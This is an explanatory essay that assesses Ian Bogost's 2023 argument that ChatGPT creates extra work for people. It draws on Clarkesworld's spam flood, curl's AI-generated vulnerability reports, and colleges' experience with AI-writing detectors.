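# Ian Bogost's 2023 essay "ChatGPT Is About to Dump More Work on Everyone" and how its argument held up

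## What Bogost argued in February 2023

The Atlantic published Ian Bogost's essay "ChatGPT Is About to Dump More Work on Everyone" in early February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bogost argues that generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request) will make more work for people, because they will have to figure out which texts a machine wrote, and their schools and employers will build procedures around the problem.

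According to Bogost's *About Me* page, he is a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, with posts in film and media studies, computer science and design. He also designs games, including Cow Clicker, a Facebook game that makes fun of Facebook games, and has written for The Atlantic since 2013.

Bogost wrote the essay in response to OpenAI's release, on 31 January 2023, of an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a given text. Fortune (2023) reported that the launch followed weeks of worry about cheating in schools and colleges, and that OpenAI cautioned users that the tool was not foolproof. (OpenAI withdrew it that July for low accuracy, according to a note the company added to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).) Bogost tells readers who fear misuse of ChatGPT that the new tool puts them "in luck, sort of", and spends the rest of the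 essay explaining that qualification.

### From one detector to every workplace

Bogost starts from the fact that OpenAI made both the chatbot and the detector. Teachers had little reason to ask whether a machine had written a student's paper until OpenAI gave students one that could, and the company then offered teachers what Bogost calls "ChatGPT's flawed remedy". The detector takes up people's time and attention, but he is not accusing OpenAI of profiteering. The tool was free, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches tool for detecting AI-generated text* (2023) noted at the time.

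Even a detector that never made a mistake would create the kind of extra work Bogost describes. A teacher would have to run papers through it, and the college would need a policy on when to do so and what happens to a student whose paper it flags. Errors add disputes to that work. Bogost does think the detector was bad, and The Atlantic essay includes a false positive, a human-written text wrongly flagged as machine-written, in which the software judged the opening of the Book of Genesis likely to be machine-written. But he expects the extra labor "no matter what ChatGPT and other AI tools ultimately do".

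Bogost argued that teachers can't avoid the extra work by refusing to use ChatGPT. Their colleagues will still debate whether it is ethical to give students' work to OpenAI as training material, their institution will still adopt a procedure, and they will still have to rework lesson plans and read emails about all of this. James Joyner, a professor of security studies who quoted most of the essay in Outside the Beltway's *Labor Saving Technology That Creates More Work*, thought parts of this list sounded whiny, since reading a couple of emails isn't hard. He still mostly agreed with Bogost, because small tasks like these pile up unseen. Universities assess professors on teaching, research and service, and reading policy emails about chatbots counts as none of them.

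Bogost's evidence comes from his own university. At the start of the semester, the provost emailed all faculty asking them to be aware of ChatGPT and consider how to react, and the university held a roundtable on it, as many others did. He describes these alongside the work schoolteachers and professors were already doing, such as raising money online for classroom supplies, renegotiating attendance since the pandemic, fixing broken classroom equipment, and managing anxious students. This is thin evidence of a burden, since one email and one roundtable might take a couple of hours of anyone's time. It does show that the response had little to do with OpenAI's detector, since the provost's email probably went out before the detector existed.

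Bogost then turns from education to the workplace. He says a manager who has outsourced some writing to a contractor will now need to check that a machine didn't produce it, since the firm could otherwise waste money, run into legal trouble or embarrass itself online. After a few such cases, the firm calls an all-staff meeting, then sends follow-up emails, and eventually perhaps requires a webinar that ends with a compliance test.

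This is the weakest step in the argument. A commenter under Joyner's post asked whether most businesses, outside a few fields such as academia and publishing, would care whether a person or a machine wrote the monthly status report, so long as it served its purpose. That objection seems right but incomplete. A teacher sets an essay to find out what the student can do, so a machine's essay defeats the purpose however good it is, whereas a status report isn't meant to test the employee's writing. How far the work spreads beyond schools should therefore depend on how often authorship matters, or how often machine-written text is bad enough to need checking anyway.

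### Hyperemployment

Bogost expected the same thing in offices because of an argument he had made in a November 2013 essay for The Atlantic, "Hyperemployment, or the Exhausting Work of the Technology User". Hyperemployment is his word for the many small, often unpaid tasks that technology adds to people's jobs and lives. Bogost (2015) reprinted the argument in *The Geek's Chihuahua*, a short book about living with Apple's products.

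Bogost describes two ways technology adds work. First, laptops, smartphones and email let people take work home and, if nobody stops them, work around the clock. Second, software lets an organization hand specialists' tasks to everyone else. With systems from SAP and Oracle, each employee does a bit of the accounting and purchasing. Data dashboards turn office workers into part-time analysts, and social media accounts turn them into part-time publicists. Email sustains this arrangement because a sender can place an obligation on someone else with almost no effort and without asking first.

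Bogost also points out that people have to open and sort their messages just to find out which ones call for action. This part of the older argument is the closest to the 2023 one, because checking work (filtering, verifying or policing text that may be machine-made) also takes effort before people can do anything with the text.

In Bogost's view, all this mainly takes people's time rather than reducing their pay. It also affects people without jobs, who do tiny bits of unpaid work for Google and Facebook. In a 2015 interview, he told The World that the marketing, accounting and procurement together were "the equivalent of multiple other real jobs", though this was an impression rather than a count of hours.

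The second mechanism, hyperemployment, is good support for the idea that tasks spread, but much weaker support for the idea that total work grows. Suppose a firm closes its travel office and has 500 employees book their own trips. Each of them now has more to do, but whether the firm spends more hours on travel depends on how much slower they are than the people who used to do it, and on how many trips they take. Bogost suspects that amateurs are slow. People end up doing other people's jobs, he writes, "instead of all the things we are competent at doing". That's plausible, but nobody can work out the total without measuring something.

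The best-known objection to the concept came within weeks and concerned its novelty. Karen Gregory, then a doctoral student in sociology at the City University of New York, wrote to a mailing list on digital labor on 17 November 2013. In *Hyperemployed or Feminized Labor?*, Gregory (2013) was uneasy about the word "employment". Farm and domestic workers, whom the main American labor law had left out, had fought for decades to count as employees. She wondered whether Bogost was describing the labor of social reproduction, the mostly unpaid housework, scheduling and care that keep people fit to turn up at a paid job. Feminist theorists had been writing about that labor for more than thirty years. She suggested that calling it employment risked avoiding the question of why some people's labor counts as work while other people's counts as "care".

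Robin James put the point more bluntly in The Society Pages, writing that "we are all our own wives and moms, so to speak". James argued that women and minorities had always worked a second shift, and that digital technology had now given one to everybody.

Bogost (2013) answered Gregory on the list 25 minutes later. He said that this was probably the most common criticism of the piece, and that the word had been "a calculated gambit". He thought that calling the arrangement exploitation had done nothing to resolve it, and that calling it employment might reach readers who did not already see a problem. He defended the label but did not rebut Gregory's historical point that much of the work was new only to people who had previously had someone else to do it.

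Her objection is weaker against the 2023 essay. Reminding and scheduling are old household jobs, whereas hardly anyone before late 2022 had to decide whether a person had written the text in front of them. (Teachers did already look for copied work, which is a similar task.) Gregory's point still applies to who does the checking. Bogost imagines schools asking parents to check that their children wrote their own homework, which would be the kind of unpaid family labor she had in mind.

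### The precedent of housework

Hyperemployment reflects a broader and older observation that labor-saving technology can create more work. Bogost touches on this when he writes of a "supposedly labor-saving effort", and Joyner says explicitly in Outside the Beltway that ChatGPT, like many "labor-saving" devices before it, "winds up creating more work". The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan studied this pattern in American housework in her 1983 book *More Work For Mother* and set out the main findings in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in Invention & Technology.

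In the early twentieth century, time studies found that the average American housewife did fifty to sixty hours of unpaid housework a week. Half a century later, she had a washing machine, a vacuum cleaner and a refrigerator, but still did fifty to sixty hours. The time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964.

Cowan gives several reasons. The machines arrived as paid help was disappearing, so housewives took over washing and cleaning that a servant, a laundress or a commercial laundry used to do. Standards of cleanliness also rose. Families changed both sheets every week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of weekly. By the 1980s a housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. The car also put an end to deliveries and made her the driver. Women spent under two hours a week travelling and shopping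 in the 1920s, but about a full working day a week by 1974.

This clearly resembles Bogost's second mechanism, since the laundress's job passed to the customer much as the purchasing clerk's passed to the office worker. But Cowan found that housework took about as long as before, not that it took longer. Families also benefited a good deal, from clean clothes and from no longer scrubbing by hand. And some technologies in her account saved an enormous amount of labor, such as the vaccines and antibiotics that eliminated weeks or months of nursing sick children at home. Her history makes it reasonable to suspect that a promised saving won't materialize, but it doesn't show that this always happens. She could draw these conclusions because researchers had been timing housewives since the early 1900s, while nobody had comparable records for ChatGPT in February 2023.

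Housework also differs from ChatGPT in a way that supports Bogost's argument. A housewife who bought a washing machine and then washed more at least had the machine, whereas the person who saves an evening by generating an essay with ChatGPT is usually not the one who has to check it.

### The forecasts

Joyner's long quotations from the essay, in Outside the Beltway, contain a series of predictions, and they are specific enough to compare with what happened:

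- **Schools.** Teachers will run suspect work through a detector, institutions will adopt procedures, and schools may send parents a guide to policing homework.
- **Contractors.** Clients will have to check that work they paid for did not come from a machine, and staff meetings and training will follow.
- **Business software.** Human resources departments may demand a report separating human from AI work before they approve a job posting. Procurement may add a step to Workday, a program for personnel and finance, to certify what vendors deliver. Salesforce, a program for sales teams, may offer a compulsory estimate of AI involvement before a salesperson can treat a contact as a serious prospect.
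- **Microsoft Office.** Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and hoped to build the technology into Office. Bogost grants that this could automate some work, but thinks it "just as likely to create new demands", as SharePoint and Teams did.
- **Working for AI.** People may get help from AI, "but more likely, you'll be working for AI".

Bogost does not hold these predictions with equal confidence. He presents the duties of teachers and of clients as things that will happen. He hedges the software forms with "maybe" and "may", and they are partly satire, so it would be unfair to fault him because Salesforce never shipped that exact feature. A fairer test is whether employers added compulsory steps to deal with AI. He gives the Office forecast even odds, and it is hard to refute. He gives the last prediction better than even odds but offers no reason for the change.

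### Three claims of different strength

Bogost makes three claims, and much of the disagreement about an essay like this comes from treating them as one. The new-work claim is that generative AI creates tasks that did not exist before. The spillover claim is that these tasks also fall on people who do not use AI. The net claim is that the added work exceeds the work saved.

Bogost supports his claim that ChatGPT creates new work by pointing to tasks such as running a detector, writing a policy and answering a provost's email. Any one of these is enough to make the claim true, so it is a modest claim. His reasons for claiming that the work also reaches people who don't use ChatGPT are better than they first look. A teacher who wants nothing to do with ChatGPT or its detector still has to follow the college's procedure, and a client who never uses a chatbot still has to wonder whether the contractor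 did.

Bogost asserts that ChatGPT will increase the total amount of work, but he doesn't show it. To do so, he would have to add up the hours that people spend on checking, meetings and forms, then subtract the hours that users save on drafting, summarizing and coding. The essay has no estimate of either. The "more work" in its title could mean new tasks or a higher total, and Bogost supports only the first. Even if ChatGPT does create work for people other than its users, total work could still fall. If a thousand office workers each save an hour a week and fifty teachers each lose five, the teachers have a real grievance, but the total falls by 750 hours a week.

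In fairness, hardly anyone could have measured the savings two months after ChatGPT came out, and an essayist writing a warning doesn't have to quantify them. Bogost has also been more hopeful about the technology. In *Can AI Help Us Connect With the Real World?*, Bogost (2026) argues that AI could help people look away from their screens.

The first two claims got an early test within the month, in a field the forecasts had not singled out. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, facing a flood of machine-written stories, closed to submissions on 20 February 2023. Bogost's essay had already been published, so he could not have used the magazine as an example.

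## Clarkesworld and the flood of machine-written submissions

Neil Clarke founded Clarkesworld in October 2006 and still edits it. The magazine had published 241 issues by its twentieth anniversary (Liptak, 2026, *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*). It normally takes submissions from anyone, year-round. Willison (2023) gave its pay rate as 12 cents a word for accepted stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, or $600 for a 5,000-word story.

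Clarke was dealing with cheats before ChatGPT. In *A Concerning Trend* (2023), a blog post from mid-February, he wrote that spam had grown slowly since the start of the pandemic, and that until recently almost all of it was plagiarism. At first people put their own names on someone else's story, and later they ran the story through rewording software. One such submission, in 2021, was a mangled version of a 1956 story by Raymond F. Jones. Clarke banned the people he caught and considered them a minor nuisance. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* put the usual number at about ten a month.

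Editor Neil Clarke banned about 100 people in January 2023 and more than 500 in February. By the time of his post, 38% of February's submissions had led to bans. On 20 February, more than 50 stories arrived before noon, and he closed submissions on the spur of the moment. He told Kotaku that the alternative was to "play whack-a-mole all day". Good e-Reader reported that he counted 700 stories by people and 500 by machines that month.

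These counts depend on Clarke's own judgment. He refused to say how he recognized the stories, to avoid helping spammers, and he assumed he had missed some. But the number of submissions alone shows a surge. Quartz gave the magazine's typical intake as 1,100 stories a month, or about 40 a day, so 50 in a morning was far above normal.

### Nearly free to write, slow to read

Before ChatGPT, the effort of writing a story limited the number of submissions. If someone thinks a 5,000-word story has one chance in a thousand of selling, the expected payment is 60 cents. Almost nobody would spend a month writing for that unless they wanted to write anyway, but it's decent pay for a minute of copying and pasting. That seems to be roughly what happened. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist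 Nathan Sanders write that, as far as the editors could tell, many submitters pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI and submitted the output.

One in a thousand was probably optimistic. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports that even among submissions that did not lead to bans, only 1.21% got past the first reading in 2025, and Clarke considers machine-written stories nowhere near good enough. But many of the submitters had come through influencers and websites promoting easy money, and a hopeless attempt took them almost no effort.

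Reading a submission took no less time than before. Clarke found it easy to reject each fake and ban its sender, but he still had to look at every one. If each takes three minutes, ten fakes a month take half an hour and 500 take 25 hours.

Clarke asked other editors and found that they had the same problem, but it was much worse for well-paying magazines that were always open to submissions than for those with short submission windows or low rates. Clarkesworld was therefore close to a worst case, and a typical publisher probably received far fewer than 500 fakes in a month.

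Clarke could have stopped most of the flood by making the magazine less open. Mind Matters (2023) quoted his reasons for not doing so. Charging a fee would lose too many genuine authors. Identity checks cost more than magazines could afford and worked badly in some regions, so requiring them would effectively ban entire countries. Accepting only authors who had submitted before would shut out new writers. Commercial AI detectors were unreliable, and he added in his blog post that short fiction magazines couldn't afford to build them into their submission systems. To some extent, Clarke chose the extra work because he thought the alternatives were worse for writers.

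### The second queue

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with a new process, which Clarke described in a post on 2 May 2025. Software he wrote checks each incoming story for suspicious patterns. If it finds none, the story goes to the slush readers, who do the first reading of unsolicited work. If it finds any, the story goes to a separate queue that the slush readers can't see, and Clarke reads it himself.

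Neil Clarke, the magazine's editor, bans an author only when he is certain that the story is generated or plagiarized. If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and flags the author so that the next submission gets a closer look. If he thinks the software was wrong, he moves the story to the main queue and checks whether the filter needs adjusting. The magazine has since published some of these stories.

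Clarke says the filter was never meant to save time. He calls it a "pressure valve". The old process broke down because generated stories threatened to outnumber human ones in the pile that everyone was reading. Now the slush readers can concentrate on stories that are probably genuine, while Clarke checks the doubtful ones himself. He reports that this has added "a substantial amount of work" to his own load, and he also has to keep changing the filter as the patterns shift. He doesn't say how many hours this takes. He does say that, with this arrangement, the magazine has got through waves significantly worse than the one that closed it.

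The flood also burdens honest authors slightly. Everyone who submits a story must declare that they did not use AI to create it, and anyone whose story is accepted confirms this again in the contract. This is close to Bogost's forecast that vendors would have to certify what they deliver. If the filter wrongly diverts a story, its author waits a few hours to a couple of weeks longer for an answer.

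Clarke also had to deal with AI text that nobody had submitted, an especially clear example of the spillover claim. For over a month in spring 2025, Google's search results included an AI-written summary with the false claim that Clarkesworld published AI-generated stories. The magazine never had, and by then Clarke had banned thousands of people for submitting them. Many people complained to Google, including some of its own employees, but the summary kept appearing.

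In January 2026, Clarke reported that the magazine had received 14,805 submissions in 2025, an average of 1,233 a month and about 130 a month more than in 2024. The total excludes generated stories that led to bans but includes those he only suspected were generated. The number of suspected stories also rose by about 130 a month, which accounts for essentially the whole increase. Without it, the magazine would have received about 1,100 stories a month, its typical intake before the flood.

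The early waves consisted of fully generated stories from outside the United States. By January 2026 Clarke was seeing a fast shift to partly generated work, and the United States had become the main source. A story that a person drafted and a chatbot polished or translated is harder to classify, and Clarke no longer tries very hard to do so. When he is unsure, he rejects the story and moves on. He says none of these stories had a chance of reaching the second round. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a human author whose style resembles a chatbot's could be rejected and flagged without knowing why.

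Clarke also says the magazine used to hold short submission windows for stories in languages other than English, with very positive results. The time he spends on AI has "temporarily derailed" them, a loss that a count of hours spent on checking would not include.

### When the machine-written text is good

Clarke's burden might ease as AI improves, since most of what he has to read is worthless to him. The software project curl is a good place to check. Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid strangers for finding security flaws. Like Clarkesworld, it offered money to anyone who sent in the right text.

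The curl project got a similar flood of reports. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg examines one worthless report. The function named in it did not exist, the crash did not happen, and even the debugging session was invented, but someone still had to establish that. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that the project was getting three or four reports a week in September 2025. Assessing a report could take from hours to several days and usually involved several members of the seven-person security team.

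LWN reported that Stenberg made people declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a bit. The project then ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

When curl returned in March to HackerOne, its previous reporting platform, the junk reports had largely stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15 to 16% of reports were now real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood. It's hard to say how much of this came from ending payments for reports, since AI tools were improving at the same time. But developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so better tools probably explain most of the change.

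Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work, partly because there were far more of them. By May 2026 curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday that month, curl received 18 in 24 hours, which Stenberg compared, in his letter of 18 May 2026, to two months' worth two years earlier. In his letter of 24 October 2026, he described a stretch of about ten a day.

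Good reports also take longer to handle than bad ones. A maintainer can close a report about a function that doesn't exist. If the report is accurate, someone has to work out whether the problem is a security flaw or an ordinary bug, write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code, and publish an advisory. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on this work, and that his wife had voiced concerns about his working hours for the first time.

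The curl maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg wrote afterwards that they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and fixing the documentation, which the reports had crowded out. The reports resumed in August. Since 26 October the project has handled minor vulnerabilities in public, hoping that outsiders will help with the work. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledged that this does not reduce the work each report takes.

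Stenberg does get something for the effort, however. In early November a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counted five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that weren't even bugs, and one whose proposed fix would have created the flaw it reported. No user had ever run into most of the bugs, and he was considering whether to stay in the program. But in September the same service had found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. It could in principle have let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading to it, although Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely.

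So the work at curl produces safer software, whereas Clarke's mostly keeps a magazine running as before. The curl work also differs from the checking Bogost predicted. Stenberg doesn't need to find out whether a machine wrote a report, since AI had a part in all of the hundreds curl received over a few months in 2026, and he doesn't much care how anyone finds a flaw. The maintainers are overloaded because so many of the reports are right. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg answered people who tell him to disregard AI reports by saying that a flaw is just as real when an AI finds it, and that ignoring it would leave users exposed.

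### Schneier and Sanders on the arms race

Schneier and Sanders argue in a February 2026 essay that these floods have a common cause. Many institutions, they say, relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit how much they received, and recipients can't keep up now that AI has removed that limit. Their examples include letters to newspapers, comments to lawmakers, court filings by people without lawyers, and job applications. They mostly assert these cases rather than measure them, but there is good evidence of the problem at academic journals. In *More Versus Better* (2026), the editors of the management journal Organization Science report that growth in low-quality, AI-augmented submissions increasingly strains their volunteer editors and reviewers. The journal rejects most of these papers, many at the first screening, but its editors still call the burden substantial.

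Schneier and Sanders see some good in the extra text. Rich people have always been able to hire someone to improve their prose, and well-funded scientists could pay for help with English. AI now gives that help to nearly everyone. They see no problem with a job seeker using it to polish a résumé or a citizen using it to write to a representative. They object to fraud, such as a lobbyist generating hundreds of letters and passing them off as the views of separate people.

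This is a real gap in Bogost's argument, since he writes mostly about the people who have to check the text and says little about those who could not easily have written it before. The criticism doesn't fit Clarkesworld well, though, because the magazine refuses stories that AI has translated or assisted, so a writer with weak English can't use the new help there. The foreign-language submission windows would have let some of those writers submit in their own language, but Clarke has put them off because of AI spam.

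The recipients of machine-written text can also use AI, as Schneier and Sanders point out. Courts use it to sort cases, employers to review applications, and some academics to review papers. Schneier and Sanders expect this to help, but not to win the arms race. Clarke and Stenberg have both automated part of the job without handing over the final decision. Clarke would "never trust an algorithm to make a final assessment". Curl uses AI tools to review proposed code changes, and Stenberg finds that they catch mistakes people miss, but he considers human reviews much better overall. Some of the patches that came with the November reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix.

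Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human from machine writing for long. They expect magazines that want only human work to end up restricting submissions to authors they trust, which is close to the option Clarke rejected in 2023. Clarkesworld was still open to everyone in 2025, when it received stories from 133 countries. The growing number of stories that Clarke can't classify suggests Schneier and Sanders are right about the trend. But he can tolerate a lot of uncertainty as long as he would have rejected the doubtful stories anyway. Uncertainty would be a much bigger problem if AI-assisted stories became good enough that he wanted to publish them.

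## AI detection in colleges

The OpenAI detector that prompted Bogost's essay caught 26% of the machine-written texts in the company's own test and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI published both figures when it launched the detector and warned people not to use it as their main basis for a decision. It withdrew the detector in July 2023.

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. At those rates, the detector flags 52 of the AI-written essays, misses the other 148, and wrongly flags 72 of the 800 human-written ones. So 72 of its 124 flags, or 58%, are wrong, and someone has to investigate every flag to find out which. If each investigation takes an hour, the college spends 124 hours to catch 52 cheating students.

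The rates come from a "challenge set" of English texts, so they might be better or worse for ordinary essays. The share of wrong flags also depends on how many students cheat. If a machine had written half the essays, only 26% of the flags would be wrong, but the college would have 175 flags to investigate.

### The "100% AI" paper

In May 2023, Bogost revisited his forecast for schools in a second Atlantic article, *The First Year of AI College Ends in Ruin*. The month before, the plagiarism-checking service Turnitin had added an AI detector to its software, with no way for teachers to opt out. Two professors in the academic program Bogost directs then found that the detector had rated papers by the same student "100% AI". One of them asked Bogost what to do, and he didn't know.

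Turnitin told Bogost that the score meant a computer had generated every sentence, and that the company was 98% certain of this. But a spokesperson also said that grammar checkers and translation software could cause false positives, and that some people "simply write very predictably". Turnitin said it drew no conclusion about misconduct. It meant the score only to help a teacher decide whether to investigate or talk to the student, and it offered a rubric and a checklist for AI misuse to help with that decision. Bogost complained that all this was more work than a teacher would ever have done before.

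The student told Bogost that he had run his text through grammar-checking software and asked ChatGPT to improve certain lines. If that's true, the score badly overstated how much AI had done, but he had still used it. Bogost couldn't have determined from a percentage alone, even an exact one, whether that was cheating.

Bogost was testing his own forecast with cases he picked, so the article can't show how common the problem was, but it does give concrete examples of new work. Matthew Boedy, an English professor at the University of North Georgia, had no firm policy to rely on when a student admitted getting an introduction and sources from ChatGPT. Boedy talked through the material with the student in person and graded the conversation. Athena Aktipis, a psychologist at Arizona State University, rebuilt a class around discussions and projects. Her students said it made them feel human in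 a way other classes didn't, so some of the extra work probably improved the teaching.

### From flags to hearings

Australian Catholic University is a large institution that acted on these scores. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reported that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures "substantially overstated" but acknowledged dismissing around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Nobody has published the staff hours spent on the referrals. If there were 6,000 and each took two hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for seven people.

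The accusations also made work for students. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs. A paramedic student handed over dozens of pages of evidence. Integrity officers asked some students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. This is strong evidence for the spillover claim, since some of the work fell on students the university cleared.

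The university dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025, and others followed. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) lists unreliability and bias against students whose first language isn't English among the reasons for dropping the detector. Mashinini's *UCT scraps flawed AI detectors* (2025) reports that the University of Cape Town stopped using detectors in October 2025. Curtin University in Australia switched off Turnitin's detector from January 2026, as it announced in *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025).

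Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, its vice provost wrote that the university had run 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin in a single term (Davis, 2026). Even a 1% false positive rate, the low end of Turnitin's own estimate, would mean up to 1,485 wrong flags. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's AI hearings ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence besides a detector score. University rules already forbade relying on a score alone, so these cases took up hearing time but could not succeed.

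Some faculty were unhappy about the cancellation. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a post in the faculty senate's forum, explained that some instructors had used a high score as a reason to compare a paper with the student's earlier writing, and asked what the university would provide to "reduce, rather than increase, faculty workload". Instructors who suspect cheating still have to investigate, but without the detector they have one fewer clue about where to start.

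Other institutions have kept detection or are testing it. Arcadia University renewed Turnitin's tool for 2026–27 after holding 13 workshops about it in one term. Portland Community College's *Pangram AI Detection* says the college is evaluating Pangram, a newer detector, as short-term help while departments change their assessments. The University of Chicago's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* reports that instructors interviewed by researchers there treat a detector's result as one signal among several. This is a sensible way to use a fallible tool, but it adds a step to the evaluation without replacing one.

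Formal policies have spread more slowly than Bogost's forecast suggested. The share of American colleges with a formal AI policy rose from 3% in 2023 to 32% in 2026, according to D2L (2026), a learning-software company that worked on the annual survey behind these figures. That survey, Tyton Partners' *Time for Class 2026* (2026), found that where a policy exists, only 22% of faculty think it is effective. But teachers have had to deal with integrity cases involving AI whether or not their college had a policy. In *The AI Challenge* (2026), AAC&U and Elon University's non-scientific survey of American faculty in late 2025, 33% said they had had such cases in their courses and another 40% said they had had them a few times.

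### Better detectors

Much of the case against detection concerns Turnitin and the early tools, but the best detectors are now far more accurate than OpenAI's was. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. Chicago Booth lists the study's roughly 2,000 human-written passages as blogs, reviews, news articles, novels and résumés, so none were student essays.

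The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages that well-known authors had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction.

The most relevant test used admissions essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy, about half of them submitted before ChatGPT was available. Among the older applications, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants and GPTZero 0.8%. Each applicant had submitted several essays, so the error rate per essay was lower. They also found no sign that international applicants got more false positives, which was one of Waterloo's concerns. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants and Pangram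 46%, although the program banned AI and required applicants to sign a statement that they hadn't used it.

These error rates are low because they count only essays that Pangram labels as AI-written. If a college also flags essays that Pangram labels "mixed," it wrongly flags between 6% and 12% of pre-ChatGPT applicants, depending on the year.

Students who cheat can still get past the detectors with some effort. When Epoch AI gave chatbots five samples of an author's work and asked them to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of the results. "Humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to avoid detection, work much better. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues tested them on academic abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Pangram and GPTZero caught less than 5% of the AI-written text after a humanizer had rewritten it.

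### What an accurate detector would leave

A detector that almost never accused an innocent student would be a big improvement, but it might not reduce the total work. If it caught all 200 machine-written essays in the earlier example of 1,000 and wrongly flagged one human-written essay, it would produce 201 flags, compared with 124 from OpenAI's detector. Teachers would have more inquiries to make, though each would probably be shorter because they could trust the result.

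In real colleges the number of correct flags could be very large. Turnitin's data show that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained more than 80% AI-written text, according to Jha (2026), in *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*. At that rate, Washington State would have had nearly 15,000 correct flags in the term Davis described, ten times his estimate of the false ones. (Some of those students would presumably have had permission to use AI, and the 10% itself comes from a detector.)

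An accurate detector might also deter students from cheating, which would reduce the number of cases. One communication professor tried this and described the results in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*. Pangram flagged none of 278 reading responses from before ChatGPT, but flagged 42% of a sample from autumn 2025 as AI-written or mixed. The next term, the professor told students that Pangram would check every response, and gave zeros for AI-written ones. The flagged share then fell to 6%. The professor doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it.

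Enforcement took a lot of work even though the detector seemed reliable. The professor also required links to each draft's version history, reviewed them, and referred students to the student conduct office if they lied. An unprecedented number of students dropped the courses in the first week that year, and the spring teaching evaluations were the professor's lowest since at least 2019. The professor concluded that "this isn't tenable" and plans to move from written responses towards in-class quizzes. This is one teacher's experience, with samples of about 50 responses a term, but false positives probably don't explain these problems.

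Disputes over permitted use would also remain. Karr and colleagues asked a chatbot to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts, giving it only the abstracts to work from. Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of the results, and GPTZero 38 to 49%. Neither had flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. The researchers treat this as a stand-in for help a college might allow, which is a bit generous because the chatbot was told to rewrite the text and make it sound more human, not just fix the grammar. Still, the flags were correct in that AI had changed the wording, and a college that allows this kind of polishing would have to work out which flagged students had done only that.

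AI help with research and planning is harder to detect. In *Student AI use*, the same communication professor describes students who get a thesis, sources, summaries and an outline from a chatbot and then write the essay themselves. The professor considers this close to misconduct. Even a perfect detector of machine-written prose would pass the essay, because the student wrote the sentences. The college would first have to decide whether an outline from a chatbot is allowed, and then someone would have to read the student's chat logs or ask questions about the work.

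### Back to the exam room

Colleges can avoid having to determine who wrote an essay by watching students work. In *Time for Class 2026*, 23% of faculty had gone back to in-class or supervised formats such as blue books, the booklets American students use for handwritten exams. Another 24% were redesigning assessments around AI, and the rest hadn't changed much. The University of New England in Australia has reorganized all its assessment so that students may use AI freely in learning tasks but take separate tests under controlled conditions. UNE says it therefore no longer needs Turnitin's AI indicator.

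This removes most of the checking but adds other work. D2L's *How Faculty Respond to AI in Assessment Is Defining Student Outcomes* lists design and grading time among the top challenges for both faculty who return to supervised formats and those who redesign around AI. Davis, who cancelled Washington State's detector, told instructors they now had to do "the hard work of reengineering assessments". According to the forum post replying to Davis, online and writing-heavy courses could not easily switch to in-person tests.

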